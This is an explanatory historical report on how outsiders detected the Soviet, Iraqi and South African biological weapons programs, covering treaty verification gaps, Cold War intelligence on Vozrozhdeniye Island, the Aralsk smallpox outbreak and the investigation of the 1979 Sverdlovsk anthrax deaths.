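# How State Biological Weapons Programs Were Uncovered: The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa

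## What counts as a biological weapons program, and as uncovering one

A biological weapons program is an organized effort by a state to turn microbes or toxins (the poisons that living things make) into weapons. The Soviet Union, Iraq and apartheid South Africa each ran one in secret in the last decades of the twentieth century, and outsiders later learned a good deal about all three. The Soviet program was by far the largest. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts it at about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians in 40 to 50 facilities. Foreign governments already suspected that the program existed when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, but he described one about ten times as large as Western intelligence had supposed.

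A program of that size needs buildings, suppliers, salaries and a steady intake of graduates, yet none of these revealed its scale. This was partly because of Soviet secrecy, but also because weapons work in biology looks very much like peaceful work and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. The last two reasons apply to other countries too.

### The parts of a program and their civilian twins

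A complete program begins with a political decision and a budget. Scientists study and test candidate microbes and toxins. Factories produce the chosen agents in quantity, and engineers build weapons to carry them. The armed forces store the weapons, write a doctrine for their use and train troops to follow it. Many states that started a program never completed all of these steps.

Almost every item on that list has a civilian counterpart. Laboratories study dangerous microbes to treat people, protect livestock and make vaccines. Smithson points out that weapons plants grow bacteria in the same kind of fermenters that manufacturers use to make medicines, dairy products, alcoholic drinks and biofuels. Specialists call such equipment, and the materials and knowledge that go with it, dual use because it serves both civilian biology and weapons work. A state can also make its cover story partly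 true by producing civilian goods at its weapons plants. Many of the Soviet plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of security affairs, argues that a biological weapons program usually becomes observable only with large-scale weapons production, dissemination trials and military training, and that early development is much harder to find. The program of a state that stops short of those steps, or needs only small quantities, may never be noticed.

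Defensive work can also be hard to tell apart from a weapons program, sometimes even for the people doing it. A government that fears attack has good reason to study the agents an enemy might use, vaccinate its soldiers and train them in protective masks, but these measures can look like preparation for attack. Soviet recruits advanced through several levels of security clearance. By Smithson's account, their superiors told them at the second level that the work served only to defend the country against an American program, and they learned at the third that it was offensive. Foreign analysts, who might have only a photograph of the laboratory's roof, had little chance of identifying the work's purpose when people inside could misunderstand it.

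### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and entered into force on March 26, 1975. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons. Its first article bans any agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", together with weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The jurist Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, an introductory note to the treaty, calls this a criterion of type, quantity and purpose. Because the treaty uses this criterion instead of a list of forbidden microbes, it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. But finding a culture of a dangerous microbe is not enough to prove a violation.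 An observer must also show that the amount is too large or that the intended use is not peaceful.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), no permanent body is responsible for checking compliance. Tuzmukhamedov notes that other arms treaties of the period had some means of checking. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agreements on American and Soviet strategic weapons relied on each side's satellites and radars. Parties to the BWC promise only to consult one another about problems. If that fails, a party may complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may then investigate. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments and also held a veto on the Council. In 1991 the Council sent inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to look for biological weapons in Iraq, but it acted under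 a resolution that followed the Gulf War, not under the BWC. UNSCOM examined Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs until 1998.

The lack of an impartial way to check for weapons programs also hurt countries that didn't have one. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Whatever the KGB's chiefs believed, the scientists had no impartial finding to weigh against what they were told.

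Governments have tried to fill the gap, and *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) traces the main attempt. A group of government experts examined 21 possible verification measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty. Negotiators then met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to draft a binding protocol, but the last full draft still had more than a thousand pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected a compromise text in mid-2001, saying it would be ineffective. The US government also worried about exposing secrets of its own biodefense work, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would take commercial information. Other major powers shared some of the American doubts, so the United States was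 less isolated than it appeared.

The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit has a staff of four for 189 member states, according to its own background paper (2025). They handle administration and collect the annual reports in which governments describe their laboratories, biodefense work, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. By September 12, 2025, 108 states had sent in that year's report. The unit has no mandate to check whether the reports are true or complete, and a government with a secret program can leave it out. A working group has been discussing compliance and verification again since 2023. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

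### Who can know, and how

Without a standing inspectorate, knowledge of secret programs has come from wherever governments, journalists and scholars could get it.

A human source is a witness, émigré, informer or defector who passes on what they know. A defector is an insider who leaves a state and tells its secrets to another government or body. Human sources can explain a program's purpose, which instruments cannot record. They can also be mistaken or dishonest, and they know only what their posts let them see. Few Soviet weapons scientists knew the full scope of the work even in their own institutes. Zilinskas adds that managers on the civilian side lacked the clearance to learn how top-level decisions were made.

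Technical intelligence is information collected by instruments, chiefly satellite and aircraft images and intercepted communications. Open-source intelligence is the analysis of material that anyone can read or buy, such as newspapers, scientific papers, trade data and commercial satellite images. In these three cases, neither often provided the decisive fact, because the buildings had few distinctive outward features and the states strongly influenced what was published. Soviet censors, for example, reviewed newspapers and broadcasts before they reached the public.

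Inspectors can enter facilities, question staff, take samples and compare what they hear with purchase records, but they need the host government's consent or enough outside pressure to force access. Documents may settle what interviews leave vague, especially dates, orders and money, but a secret program's files usually stay closed while the regime that wrote them is in power, and sometimes longer. Foreign forces captured Iraqi records after the 2003 invasion. In Russia, all the Soviet program's documents from the time were still classified when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, long after the Soviet state fell.

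### Three stages of uncovering

People may mean different events when they say a program was uncovered, so this report separates three stages. The first lead is the earliest information that pointed outsiders to a program or site. Confirmation is evidence strong enough that informed skeptics, or the state itself, accepted that the program existed. A full account is knowledge of its scale, sites, people and purpose.

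The Soviet program was uncovered in stages. Three years before Pasechnik defected, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* had already stated that the Soviets were developing and producing biological agents, and that the United States had followed the program for decades. But a rival's intelligence service had an obvious interest in saying so, and specialists in Western governments did not persuade even their own superiors that the danger was real until about 1989 to 1991. Pasechnik's testimony did much to confirm the program for those officials. The plainest confirmation for everyone else came in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the country had run an offensive program in violation of the treaty.

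A fuller account took longer and drew on many more people. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) is 960 pages long and based largely on interviews with former staff, scientists' memoirs and the work of Russian reporters. It is still incomplete where the military kept its own institutes closed. An intelligence agency could therefore correctly claim to have known about the program early, a defector to have changed minds about it, and a pair of historians to have explained what it was.

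The stages don't always occur in this order. Pasechnik described much of the Soviet program's scale well before Moscow admitted that the program existed. Success at one stage also doesn't guarantee success at the next. American analysts were right that the Soviet program existed but badly misjudged its size.

### How many programs there have been

*A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (Carus, 2017) gives the most careful public count of state programs. Carus examined the evidence cited for each state on earlier experts' lists of suspects, and found 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a program at some time in that century. The number active at once ranged from none in 1920 to possibly as many as eight in 1990. Most programs were small and unsophisticated, and many were short-lived.

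These figures give a rough base rate, meaning the share of possible cases that are real programs. The United Nations had 159 members at the end of 1990, so even if all eight possible programs were real, about one state in twenty had one. The share of individual buildings would be far lower, since even the huge Soviet program occupied only some dozens of sites, and the world has a great many laboratories, dairies, breweries and drug factories. Any system that searches for weapons sites, including the AI systems that some now propose, has to pick them out from a far larger number of other sites.

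Carus's count of 23 is uncertain because it combines proven cases with countries that only "possibly had" a program. He also names 18 countries that never had a program and three that considered one without pursuing it. If most of the 18 came from the lists he was checking, much of what experts once suspected was wrong. In September 1991, the *Guardian* reported in a front-page headline that eleven countries were defying the ban, three more than Carus's highest figure for 1990.

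Surveys can also undercount programs, because they can't include one that nobody has found. In a companion history, *A Short History of Biological Warfare*, Carus observes that governments have destroyed some of the records and that others remain classified. Counting by state also hides differences in scale. Rhodesia's program in the 1970s counts as much as the Soviet Union's, although its technical staff may have consisted of one scientist and perhaps an assistant.

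### The three programs in outline

The Soviet program began about 1928 with a secret decree, and Zilinskas divides it into two generations. The first worked with microbes as they occur in nature. About 1972, just as Moscow was signing the treaty, the leadership launched a second, much larger effort based on the new methods of genetic engineering. The government hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization founded in 1973. The program was meant to supply weapons for a major war and to match the American program, which Soviet officials doubted had ended. The University of Bradford's *Background Brief 1* gives a peak of 25,000 to 60,000 workers and leaves open whether all of them knew what they were contributing to, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas estimate 65,000, including support staff. Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop in 1992, but Zilinskas believes that parts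 of it have continued in Russia.

Iraq's program arose from a perceived threat from Iran and Israel. The University of Bradford dates it from 1974 or 1975 to 1991, but the end date is Iraq's own account, and UNSCOM believed that Iraq continued to preserve the capability until 1995. The article in War on the Rocks ranks the program's size between the huge Soviet program and a group of much smaller ones. Iraq had filled weapons by the end of 1990.

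South Africa's Project Coast was a secret chemical and biological warfare program that ran from 1981 to 1995, under the apartheid government and briefly after it. The program was small. Its biological side focused on poisons for assassinating enemies of the state at home and abroad, according to the University of Bradford, and had little to do with battlefields. Such work does not require a proving ground, a large factory or troop training, which are the things that most often expose a program.

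## What outsiders could see of the Soviet program before 1979

Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of making biological weapons long before they could describe the program. In February 1938 Kliment Voroshilov, the commissar for defense, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against any enemy who used them first. Western newspapers printed the speech. Zilinskas reports that the Kremlin thought it a gross indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda held that only capitalist states possessed such weapons. In *The Probability of Soviet Employment of BW and CW* (biological and chemical warfare), an estimate for 1951 to 1954, American intelligence agencies judged it "highly probable" that the Soviets had an extensive program.

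*The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret 1965 CIA article by Lexow and Hoptman, said there was no firm evidence of an offensive Soviet program. Analysts had earlier been confident that one existed, largely because the United States had a large program and Japan had run one during the war, and they assumed Moscow would want one too. When they looked for proof, they found much less than they expected, although the Soviets had not given up the work in the meantime.

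### Vozrozhdeniye Island

Outsiders' best lead came from German intelligence files and concerned Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its intelligence officers questioned prisoners of war who had worked at Soviet military sites. One of these officers, Walter Hirsch, came into American custody in 1945, and in 1951 a report he had compiled drew American attention to the island. According to Hirsch, the Soviets had moved their field trials there in 1936 because their previous range was too close to a town. Most of his report dealt with chemical weapons, and because much of that material matched what the Americans already knew, they gave some credence to the rest. Zilinskas writes that some of the information from German interrogations was wrong, but Hirsch was right about the island and the year. The test site closed during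 the war and reopened in the 1950s.

American analysts then read whatever they could find about the Aral Sea. The CIA's *Geographic Intelligence Report Ostrov Vozrozhdeniya* (1953) describes the island's terrain, winds, currents, lizards and algae in 30 pages, based partly on a Russian chart of 1935. The report calls the island, more than 30 miles from the mainland, an ideal place for dangerous experiments and easy to keep secret. The analysts had no evidence that anyone was conducting experiments there. Lexow and Hoptman remark that some analysts probably came to know the region better than its inhabitants did, yet they learned little about the island beyond an old fishing village and a prison camp of 1926. Two clandestine reports described measures to keep people away but did not explain what the measures protected.

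High-altitude photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings on the island, in two settlements about two and a half miles apart. One looked like a headquarters, with barracks for about 1,400 people, and the other, behind a high wall, looked like a laboratory. Tracks ran south from the walled compound to five sites, each with a tower and one or two small buildings. The island had been on the list of suspected sites for years, so the photo interpreters immediately thought of biological weapons. They then considered and discarded other explanations, including a chemical weapons range, a missile base, a fish-processing plant, a prison and a school for secret police, and felt sure only that the place was military.

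A second set of photographs, from 1959, added some buildings but no new clues. Lexow and Hoptman gave three reasons for still declining to label the island a biological weapons site:

- They expected a proving ground to have large grids for measuring how a test cloud spreads. The island's apparent grids were small and ill-defined, and did not resemble those at the Soviet chemical proving ground or at American ranges.
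- They could find no developed airstrip, no facilities for landing at night and nowhere to decontaminate aircraft.
- Some 35 buildings stood on Konstantin, a small island about three miles to the south. Anyone living there would have been downwind of the tests.

These doubts were sensible, but the comparison with American proving grounds was a poor test. Lexow and Hoptman noted that the island was free of most of the restrictions that hampered the American range on the mainland, which was a good reason to expect the Soviet range to look different. The doubt about Konstantin also depended on the people there having no part in the tests, or on Soviet commanders being unwilling to put them at risk.

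The photographic evidence was improving, too. *Recent Changes on Vozrozhdeniya and Konstantin Islands, USSR* (1964), a bulletin from the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), lists a large new grid, a runway pattern, a new test site, animal pens at the laboratory and heavy use of the roads. It also records that a grid on Konstantin had disappeared, so that island had probably been part of the range. The released text doesn't give a purpose for any of this. Lexow and Hoptman nevertheless wrote that renewed efforts since 1959 had turned up no further indications. They may not have seen the newer pictures, or may have been unable to mention them, since the bulletin was top secret and their article was only secret.

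The Americans therefore had a correct tip and good pictures of the right place, but no evidence of what the buildings were for. Lexow and Hoptman took the lack of reports as evidence against a highly developed Soviet biological weapons system, which they argued should have come to light since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had. But a well-guarded program could have gone unreported just as a small one could. Their recommendation to put more effort into recruiting or placing spies was better than this argument.

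### The 1969 estimate and Nixon's decision

On February 13, 1969, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgment, on Soviet chemical and biological warfare. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the text. Only seven of its 48 paragraphs deal with biological weapons. The agencies estimated the Soviet stock of chemical agents at about 275,000 tons and warned that the figure might be too high. They had too little evidence to estimate the types or quantities of biological agents.

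They went further than Lexow and Hoptman, however, on whether a program existed. They wrote that public health or defense could explain almost all the earlier evidence, but that recent evidence "points to the development of BW weapons". They cited vaccine studies by military scientists that had little bearing on the diseases Soviet citizens caught, and laboratory work for which they could find no satisfactory peaceful explanation.

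The estimate's best-known judgment, that the Soviets were unlikely to start biological warfare, did not imply that they had no biological weapons. The agencies thought it "highly unlikely" that Moscow would use such weapons in an initial strategic attack, because they expected political caution, the vulnerability of the Soviet population and the weapons' slow and unpredictable effects to deter it. They did not rule out use later in a general war, and they had some evidence that Soviet commanders might receive permission to use the weapons if their forces were retreating.

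In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Officials drew on the estimate at two meetings that autumn, the second on November 18, and Nixon renounced biological weapons a week later. In a summary for the review, National Security Council staff described intelligence in this field as "necessarily very limited" and stated that no nation was known to consider biological weapons vital, or even important, to its security. The intelligence was too poor to support a finding about Soviet intentions, though a hurried reader could easily mistake that statement for one.

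The estimate probably did little to bring about the renunciation. Mauroni considers the motives for the review largely political. The government faced criticism over riot-control gas in Vietnam, an incident involving sheep near an Army proving ground in Utah, and the exposure of American soldiers to nerve agent on Okinawa, and the United Nations was pressing for a ban. But firmer evidence of the Soviet program would have given opponents of the decision a stronger case.

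### What Moscow decided between 1971 and 1973

By the late 1960s Soviet military leaders had also lost some of their interest in biological weapons, which Smithson attributes to the growth of their nuclear forces. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with friends in the party and the army, revived that interest with an influential paper urging the use of the latest biotechnology for weapons. Zilinskas adds that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and that scientists appealed to the military in order to bring genetic engineering into the country.

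In 1971 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, issued a classified decree that started the modern program. In 1972 the government set up a secret council to supervise the work. The council's title mentioned only molecular biology and genetics. Another decree created Biopreparat in 1973.

The decisions behind the Soviet program were made on paper, and the organization they produced looked civilian. Outsiders lacked data on it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their judgment that American intelligence was "relatively thin" for the years before 1972 and "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s. They caution that an unknown number of reports remain classified, so the agencies may have known somewhat more than historians can now show.

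Soviet leaders also had bad information about the United States, and some of it came from the US government. In the late 1960s it ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped working on biological weapons.

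### "Nuclear blindness"

In *Nuclear Blindness*, Davis (1999) attributes the West's failure to look harder to a kind of tunnel vision in successive governments. Christopher Davis, a former British defense intelligence specialist, writes that they believed "it is only the size of the bang that matters", so a state with intercontinental nuclear missiles would have no use for germs. According to Davis, Nixon's announcement reinforced this belief by leaving the impression that biological weapons were uncontrollable and that the American program had failed to make usable ones, when it had in fact succeeded.

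Because of this belief, governments transferred or retired their technical experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after 1969. In 1979, even after the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous.

Davis was one of the specialists whom governments were slow to believe, and his account needs some qualification. The work did not stop everywhere. In March 1973, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Biological Warfare Capabilities* assessed the European communist countries. It is also unclear whether more analysts would have found the new program, since those of the 1950s and early 1960s had spent a great deal of time and money and learned very little.

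The belief was also less foolish than the name suggests, because in the late 1960s it was close to what Soviet generals themselves thought. That changed around 1971, when Ovchinnikov won the argument in Moscow. By then, Western governments were dispersing the people most likely to notice a change. The cuts probably did the most harm by leaving few officials who could recognize useful information.

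### Smallpox in Aralsk

Before 1979, outsiders did not know about a smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, that might have been useful evidence. Ten people caught the disease there between August and October 1971, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox within its borders in 1936, and its last imported outbreak had been in 1961. The authorities quarantined the city, vaccinated its people and kept trains from stopping there. They did not inform the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required them to.

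The outbreak remained unknown abroad for thirty years. In late 2001 Petr Burgasov, a retired general who had held a high post in the weapons program, told the newspaper *Moscow News* that a smallpox test on Vozrozhdeniye had killed civilians in Aralsk. He said he had reported it to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who ordered him not to say another word about it. Around the same time Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a disease research center in Kazakhstan, gave the secret Soviet medical report on the outbreak to American researchers. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) published the report in English.

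The first patient was a young technician on a ship surveying the Aral Sea. The Soviet doctors suggested that she had caught smallpox ashore at one of the ship's ports of call, or that the virus had come overland from Afghanistan, where the disease still circulated. Tucker and Zilinskas argue that the ship passed too close to the island during a weapons test. Zilinskas told the broadcaster RFE/RL (2002) that the Afghan route made no sense without cases in the Soviet republics along the way, and nobody had reported any. This argument is good but not conclusive, since the Soviet authorities concealed epidemics, including the one in Aralsk.

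The evidence for a test seems circumstantial, as Rigdon and Fricker call it, although a test remains the most likely explanation. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, told RFE/RL that the evidence was "not circumstantial", but he relied on what colleagues had told him years afterwards and on Burgasov's interview. Burgasov had given no year for the test and said that he had guessed at the cause of the outbreak. The secrecy does not prove that there was a test, because Soviet officials often hid ordinary epidemics to protect the country's image.

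In this case Western analysts had no evidence to misread. A report to the World Health Organization would not have proved that a weapons program existed, since smallpox still occurred naturally in several countries. But it would have revealed an unexplained outbreak in a port on the same sea as the island the United States had been photographing since 1957, giving American interpreters a reason to re-examine the photographs.

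## The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, from rumor to proof

Eight years after the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. This time news of the outbreak reached other countries, though it took six months. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of sheep and cattle, and its spores can survive in soil for many years. People usually catch it through the skin when they handle infected animals. They can also catch it by eating infected meat or breathing in spores, and these forms are usually fatal without treatment.

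Governments and scientists argued for fifteen years over whether the people of Sverdlovsk had caught anthrax by eating bad meat or by breathing in spores. Bad meat would have meant that the Soviet authorities were guilty of poor food inspection and secrecy. But if the victims had inhaled spores, the most likely source was Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city, and the Soviet Union had probably violated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

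### Rumors from émigrés

In early October 1979 *Possev*, a Russian-language magazine that an anti-Soviet émigré group published in Frankfurt, printed the first report of the outbreak. The short unsigned story described a germ accident that had killed thousands of people that spring, but it did not name the disease and wrongly placed the accident in Novosibirsk, in Siberia. In January 1980 *Possev* printed a longer account, signed only "N.N.", which named Sverdlovsk and anthrax. According to N.N., an explosion at the military settlement Number 19 had released a cloud of bacteria, which a north wind carried over the village of Kashino. N.N. wrote that the first victims fell ill on April 4 and that about a thousand people died.

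In *Russian germ war fiasco* (1980), Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet-born biochemist working in London, traced how this story spread. He found that the West German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* had reprinted most of it in February, and that *Nature* had repeated it in March without giving the source. A reader who saw all three versions could easily have mistaken one source for three. In April *Possev* conceded that its October story had really been about Sverdlovsk. One clue in that story was its mention of Uktus, a suburb of Sverdlovsk.

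American intelligence had its own informants by then. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 declassified documents on the case. The earliest, a CIA report of October 15, 1979, contains an émigré's account of an accident at the "biological warfare institute" in Sverdlovsk that had killed 40 to 60 people in May. The émigré had the month wrong but came much closer to the true number of deaths than the newspapers did. The CIA's analysts noted that the city had a suspect installation and that the disease might be anthrax, but concluded that they had too little evidence to blame illegal weapons stocks. Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reached the same view, although it had also heard that the military had quarantined the city.

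As these reports came in, analysts went back to the satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring. Wampler and Blanton write that the analysts found signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by Dmitriy Ustinov, the defense minister. This evidence was months old, but the analysts had needed the rumors to know where and when to look. Even then, the images did not establish the cause. Soviet doctors later said that the police had set up roadblocks to keep uninspected meat out of the city, and the images could not show what the guards were searching for.

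### What the agencies concluded in 1980

By mid-January the CIA thought that new intelligence had strengthened the case for an accident at a weapons installation, though it still described the size of the accident and the exact microbe as conjecture. On March 3 the DIA reported that many of the victims had worked at a ceramics factory near the military site, which later proved to be among the most useful details in the file.

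In the middle of the month, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee issued a joint judgment. Its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, which people catch by breathing in spores, and that an accident at the military facility had caused it. It also argued, in the terms of the BWC's first article, that so many deaths implied more of the microbe than any peaceful purpose could require. The committee considered other explanations, including an accident in making or testing a vaccine, but found that none fit. It saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare agent program at Sverdlovsk.

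The State Department dissented from this last step. It agreed that the accident was evidence of biological warfare stocks, but did not think the evidence showed that the facility was currently producing weapons. This disagreement was narrower than the public dispute that followed, and the State Department's objection was reasonable. An accident in April 1979 might have involved old stocks, and nobody outside knew what the facility was doing a year later. By October 1981, an Army summary gave the committee's own view in weaker terms, with it now highly probable that the Soviets still had some anthrax for warfare, but only "possible" that they had an active program at the site.

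The declassified text does not show the committee's sources. Wampler and Blanton describe the evidence as mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Similar accounts arrived over the next few years. Two dentists repeated what friends in Sverdlovsk's hospitals had told them, and a resident spoke of an incident at a "special factory". Others had heard that a gas explosion had killed a hundred people, or that a chemical plant had blown up. The informants agreed that something bad had happened in the city in the spring of 1979, but few were in a position to know what it was.

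In mid-March the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry for an explanation. Before the ministry answered, a State Department spokesman announced that there were "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* cited this statement as an example of the Carter administration's habit of overreacting. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the ministry replied on March 20, confirming an outbreak of anthrax in March and April 1979 but attributing it to natural causes and denying any connection to the BWC. The Americans then proposed confidential talks between the two countries' medical and veterinary specialists, but Moscow provided no such experts for years.

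### The case for tainted meat

Medvedev set out the main medical objection to the American theory in July 1980. He wrote that pulmonary anthrax developed within hours of infection and killed within two to three days. A single cloud of spores should therefore have caused a short, violent outbreak, but every account from Sverdlovsk described one that lasted for weeks. He also pointed out that manufacturers of anthrax vaccine had to grow the bacteria in large amounts, so even a laboratory accident would not prove that anyone was making weapons.

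American analysts had also noticed the problem with the timing. They proposed that the outbreak had two stages, in which some people died first from breathing in spores and others died later from eating the meat of cattle infected by the same cloud. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time advocate of a ban on biological weapons, to review the file. He doubted the informants because their reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which the two-stage explanation required. An American professor who had arrived in Sverdlovsk in mid-April 1979 also told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson was also cautious because of the "yellow rain" affair, in which the same agencies accused Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia on evidence that he helped to discredit.

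The Soviet Union published little at first. An article in a medical journal in May 1980 said that contaminated feed had probably infected privately owned livestock, and that people had then caught anthrax from the animals and their meat. It gave no case count and mentioned no deaths. A legal magazine later reported that two people had been convicted of selling meat from sick animals. In the United States, the outbreak remained a source of distrust in arms control. Lederberg (1986), in *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, called it one of the principal incidents that had hindered confidence in Soviet behavior.

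Meselson persuaded Soviet officials to let him question four of the physicians in Moscow in August 1986. In April 1988 two of the four and a colleague presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) gives the details. By the physicians' account, a meat-processing plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, had failed to sterilize a 29-ton lot of bone meal, a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. The lot went on sale on March 25, 1979, and the first animal fell ill four days later. Owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. Doctors diagnosed anthrax in 96 people, 79 with the intestinal form and 17 with the skin form. Of the intestinal patients, 64 died. Almost a third of the intestinal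 cases were workers at the ceramics factory, which had received a delivery of carcasses on April 8.

Several facts made the account credible. The physicians had worked in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and they showed color autopsy photographs of victims' intestines covered with bleeding lesions. They also had a leaflet from April 18, 1979 that warned residents against uninspected meat. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks elsewhere, including one among pigs in Ohio in 1952. In the Russian city of Yaroslavl, 27 people had died in 1927, probably from eating infected sausage. Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known", and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

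It also had a weakness that medical detail could not fix, because the Soviet government had chosen the witnesses and held the records. The senior member of the delegation was Petr Burgasov, the general who later spoke of a smallpox test near Aralsk. He had been deputy minister of health in 1979. When Meselson's group asked him in 1988 what the military facility in Sverdlovsk was for, he referred them to the defense ministry.

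The intelligence agencies responded in private. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum that a senior intelligence officer wrote two days after the first meeting, granted that the new version was "plausible" but listed facts that it explained badly. Two-thirds of the patients were men and nearly all were adults, yet no household had more than one case. Because families eat together, Einsel thought this pattern pointed to an accident that exposed people at work. He added that the Soviet Union normally recorded about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year, and that the government had admitted the high number in Sverdlovsk only in 1986.

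The physicians answered the point about households by saying that families kept scarce meat for the man who did the heaviest work, and that children ate inspected meat at school. These explanations were strained, and the CIA called them fabrications in a May 1988 report, but outsiders could not disprove them without knowing where each victim had lived, worked and eaten.

On the evidence available in 1988, the meat account was worth considering, and Meselson was right to ask for a full investigation. He went too far in treating it as the better supported of the two explanations, since it rested on the word of a government with strong reasons to lie. The American government had also gone beyond its evidence. The DIA pamphlet that Einsel attached to his memorandum describes an explosion, hundreds of deaths, total military control of the response within two weeks and aircraft spraying disinfectant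 on roofs, none of which later investigators confirmed.

### Tissue from 42 victims

New evidence from inside Russia broke the deadlock. In 1990 Soviet newspapers, newly free to cover the subject, began interviewing Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official explanation. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two local pathologists who had performed autopsies during the outbreak, had kept their notes, along with preserved organs and tissue samples from 42 of the dead.

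Meselson had been asking since 1983 to bring outside scientists to the city, and he received an invitation in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. His team spent two weeks there in June. According to Meselson's *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), Abramova and Grinberg re-examined the tissue with two team members, David Walker, an American pathologist, and Olga Yampolskaya, a Moscow physician who had treated victims in 1979 and had supported the meat account in 1986. The four published their results in March 1993 as *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*.

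The tissue showed how the bacteria had entered the body. Lymph nodes filter fluid that drains from nearby organs, so the nodes nearest the point of entry are usually damaged first and most severely. The nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 victims, while those that drain the intestines had bled in only nine. Thirty-nine victims also had bleeding lesions in the stomach or intestines, but the pathologists traced these to bacteria that had spread from the chest through the blood. The photographs that had impressed American audiences in 1988 could therefore have been genuine, but they showed a late effect of the disease that the audiences had mistaken for its cause.

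The pathologists had few good descriptions of intestinal anthrax in humans to compare their cases with, but the pattern they found was so uniform that this hardly weakens their argument. A more serious limit was that tissue could show that the victims had inhaled spores but not where the spores had come from, since workers can also inhale them from contaminated hides or wool.

### Where the victims were on April 2

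To find the source, Meselson's team had to work out where each victim had been at the moment of infection, thirteen years after the event and without the hospital files. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published the result in the journal *Science*. They pieced together the cases from several incomplete records and checked each against the others:

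- The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, with their addresses. Officials had compiled it from KGB records in order to compensate the families.
- Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their families. The interviewers asked above all where the patient had worked and spent the days before falling ill.
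- One section of a city cemetery held the anthrax victims. The team found 61 grave markers there with names from the list and five that had lost their names.
- The pathologists' notes covered 42 autopsies, and surviving hospital lists named about 110 people whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax.

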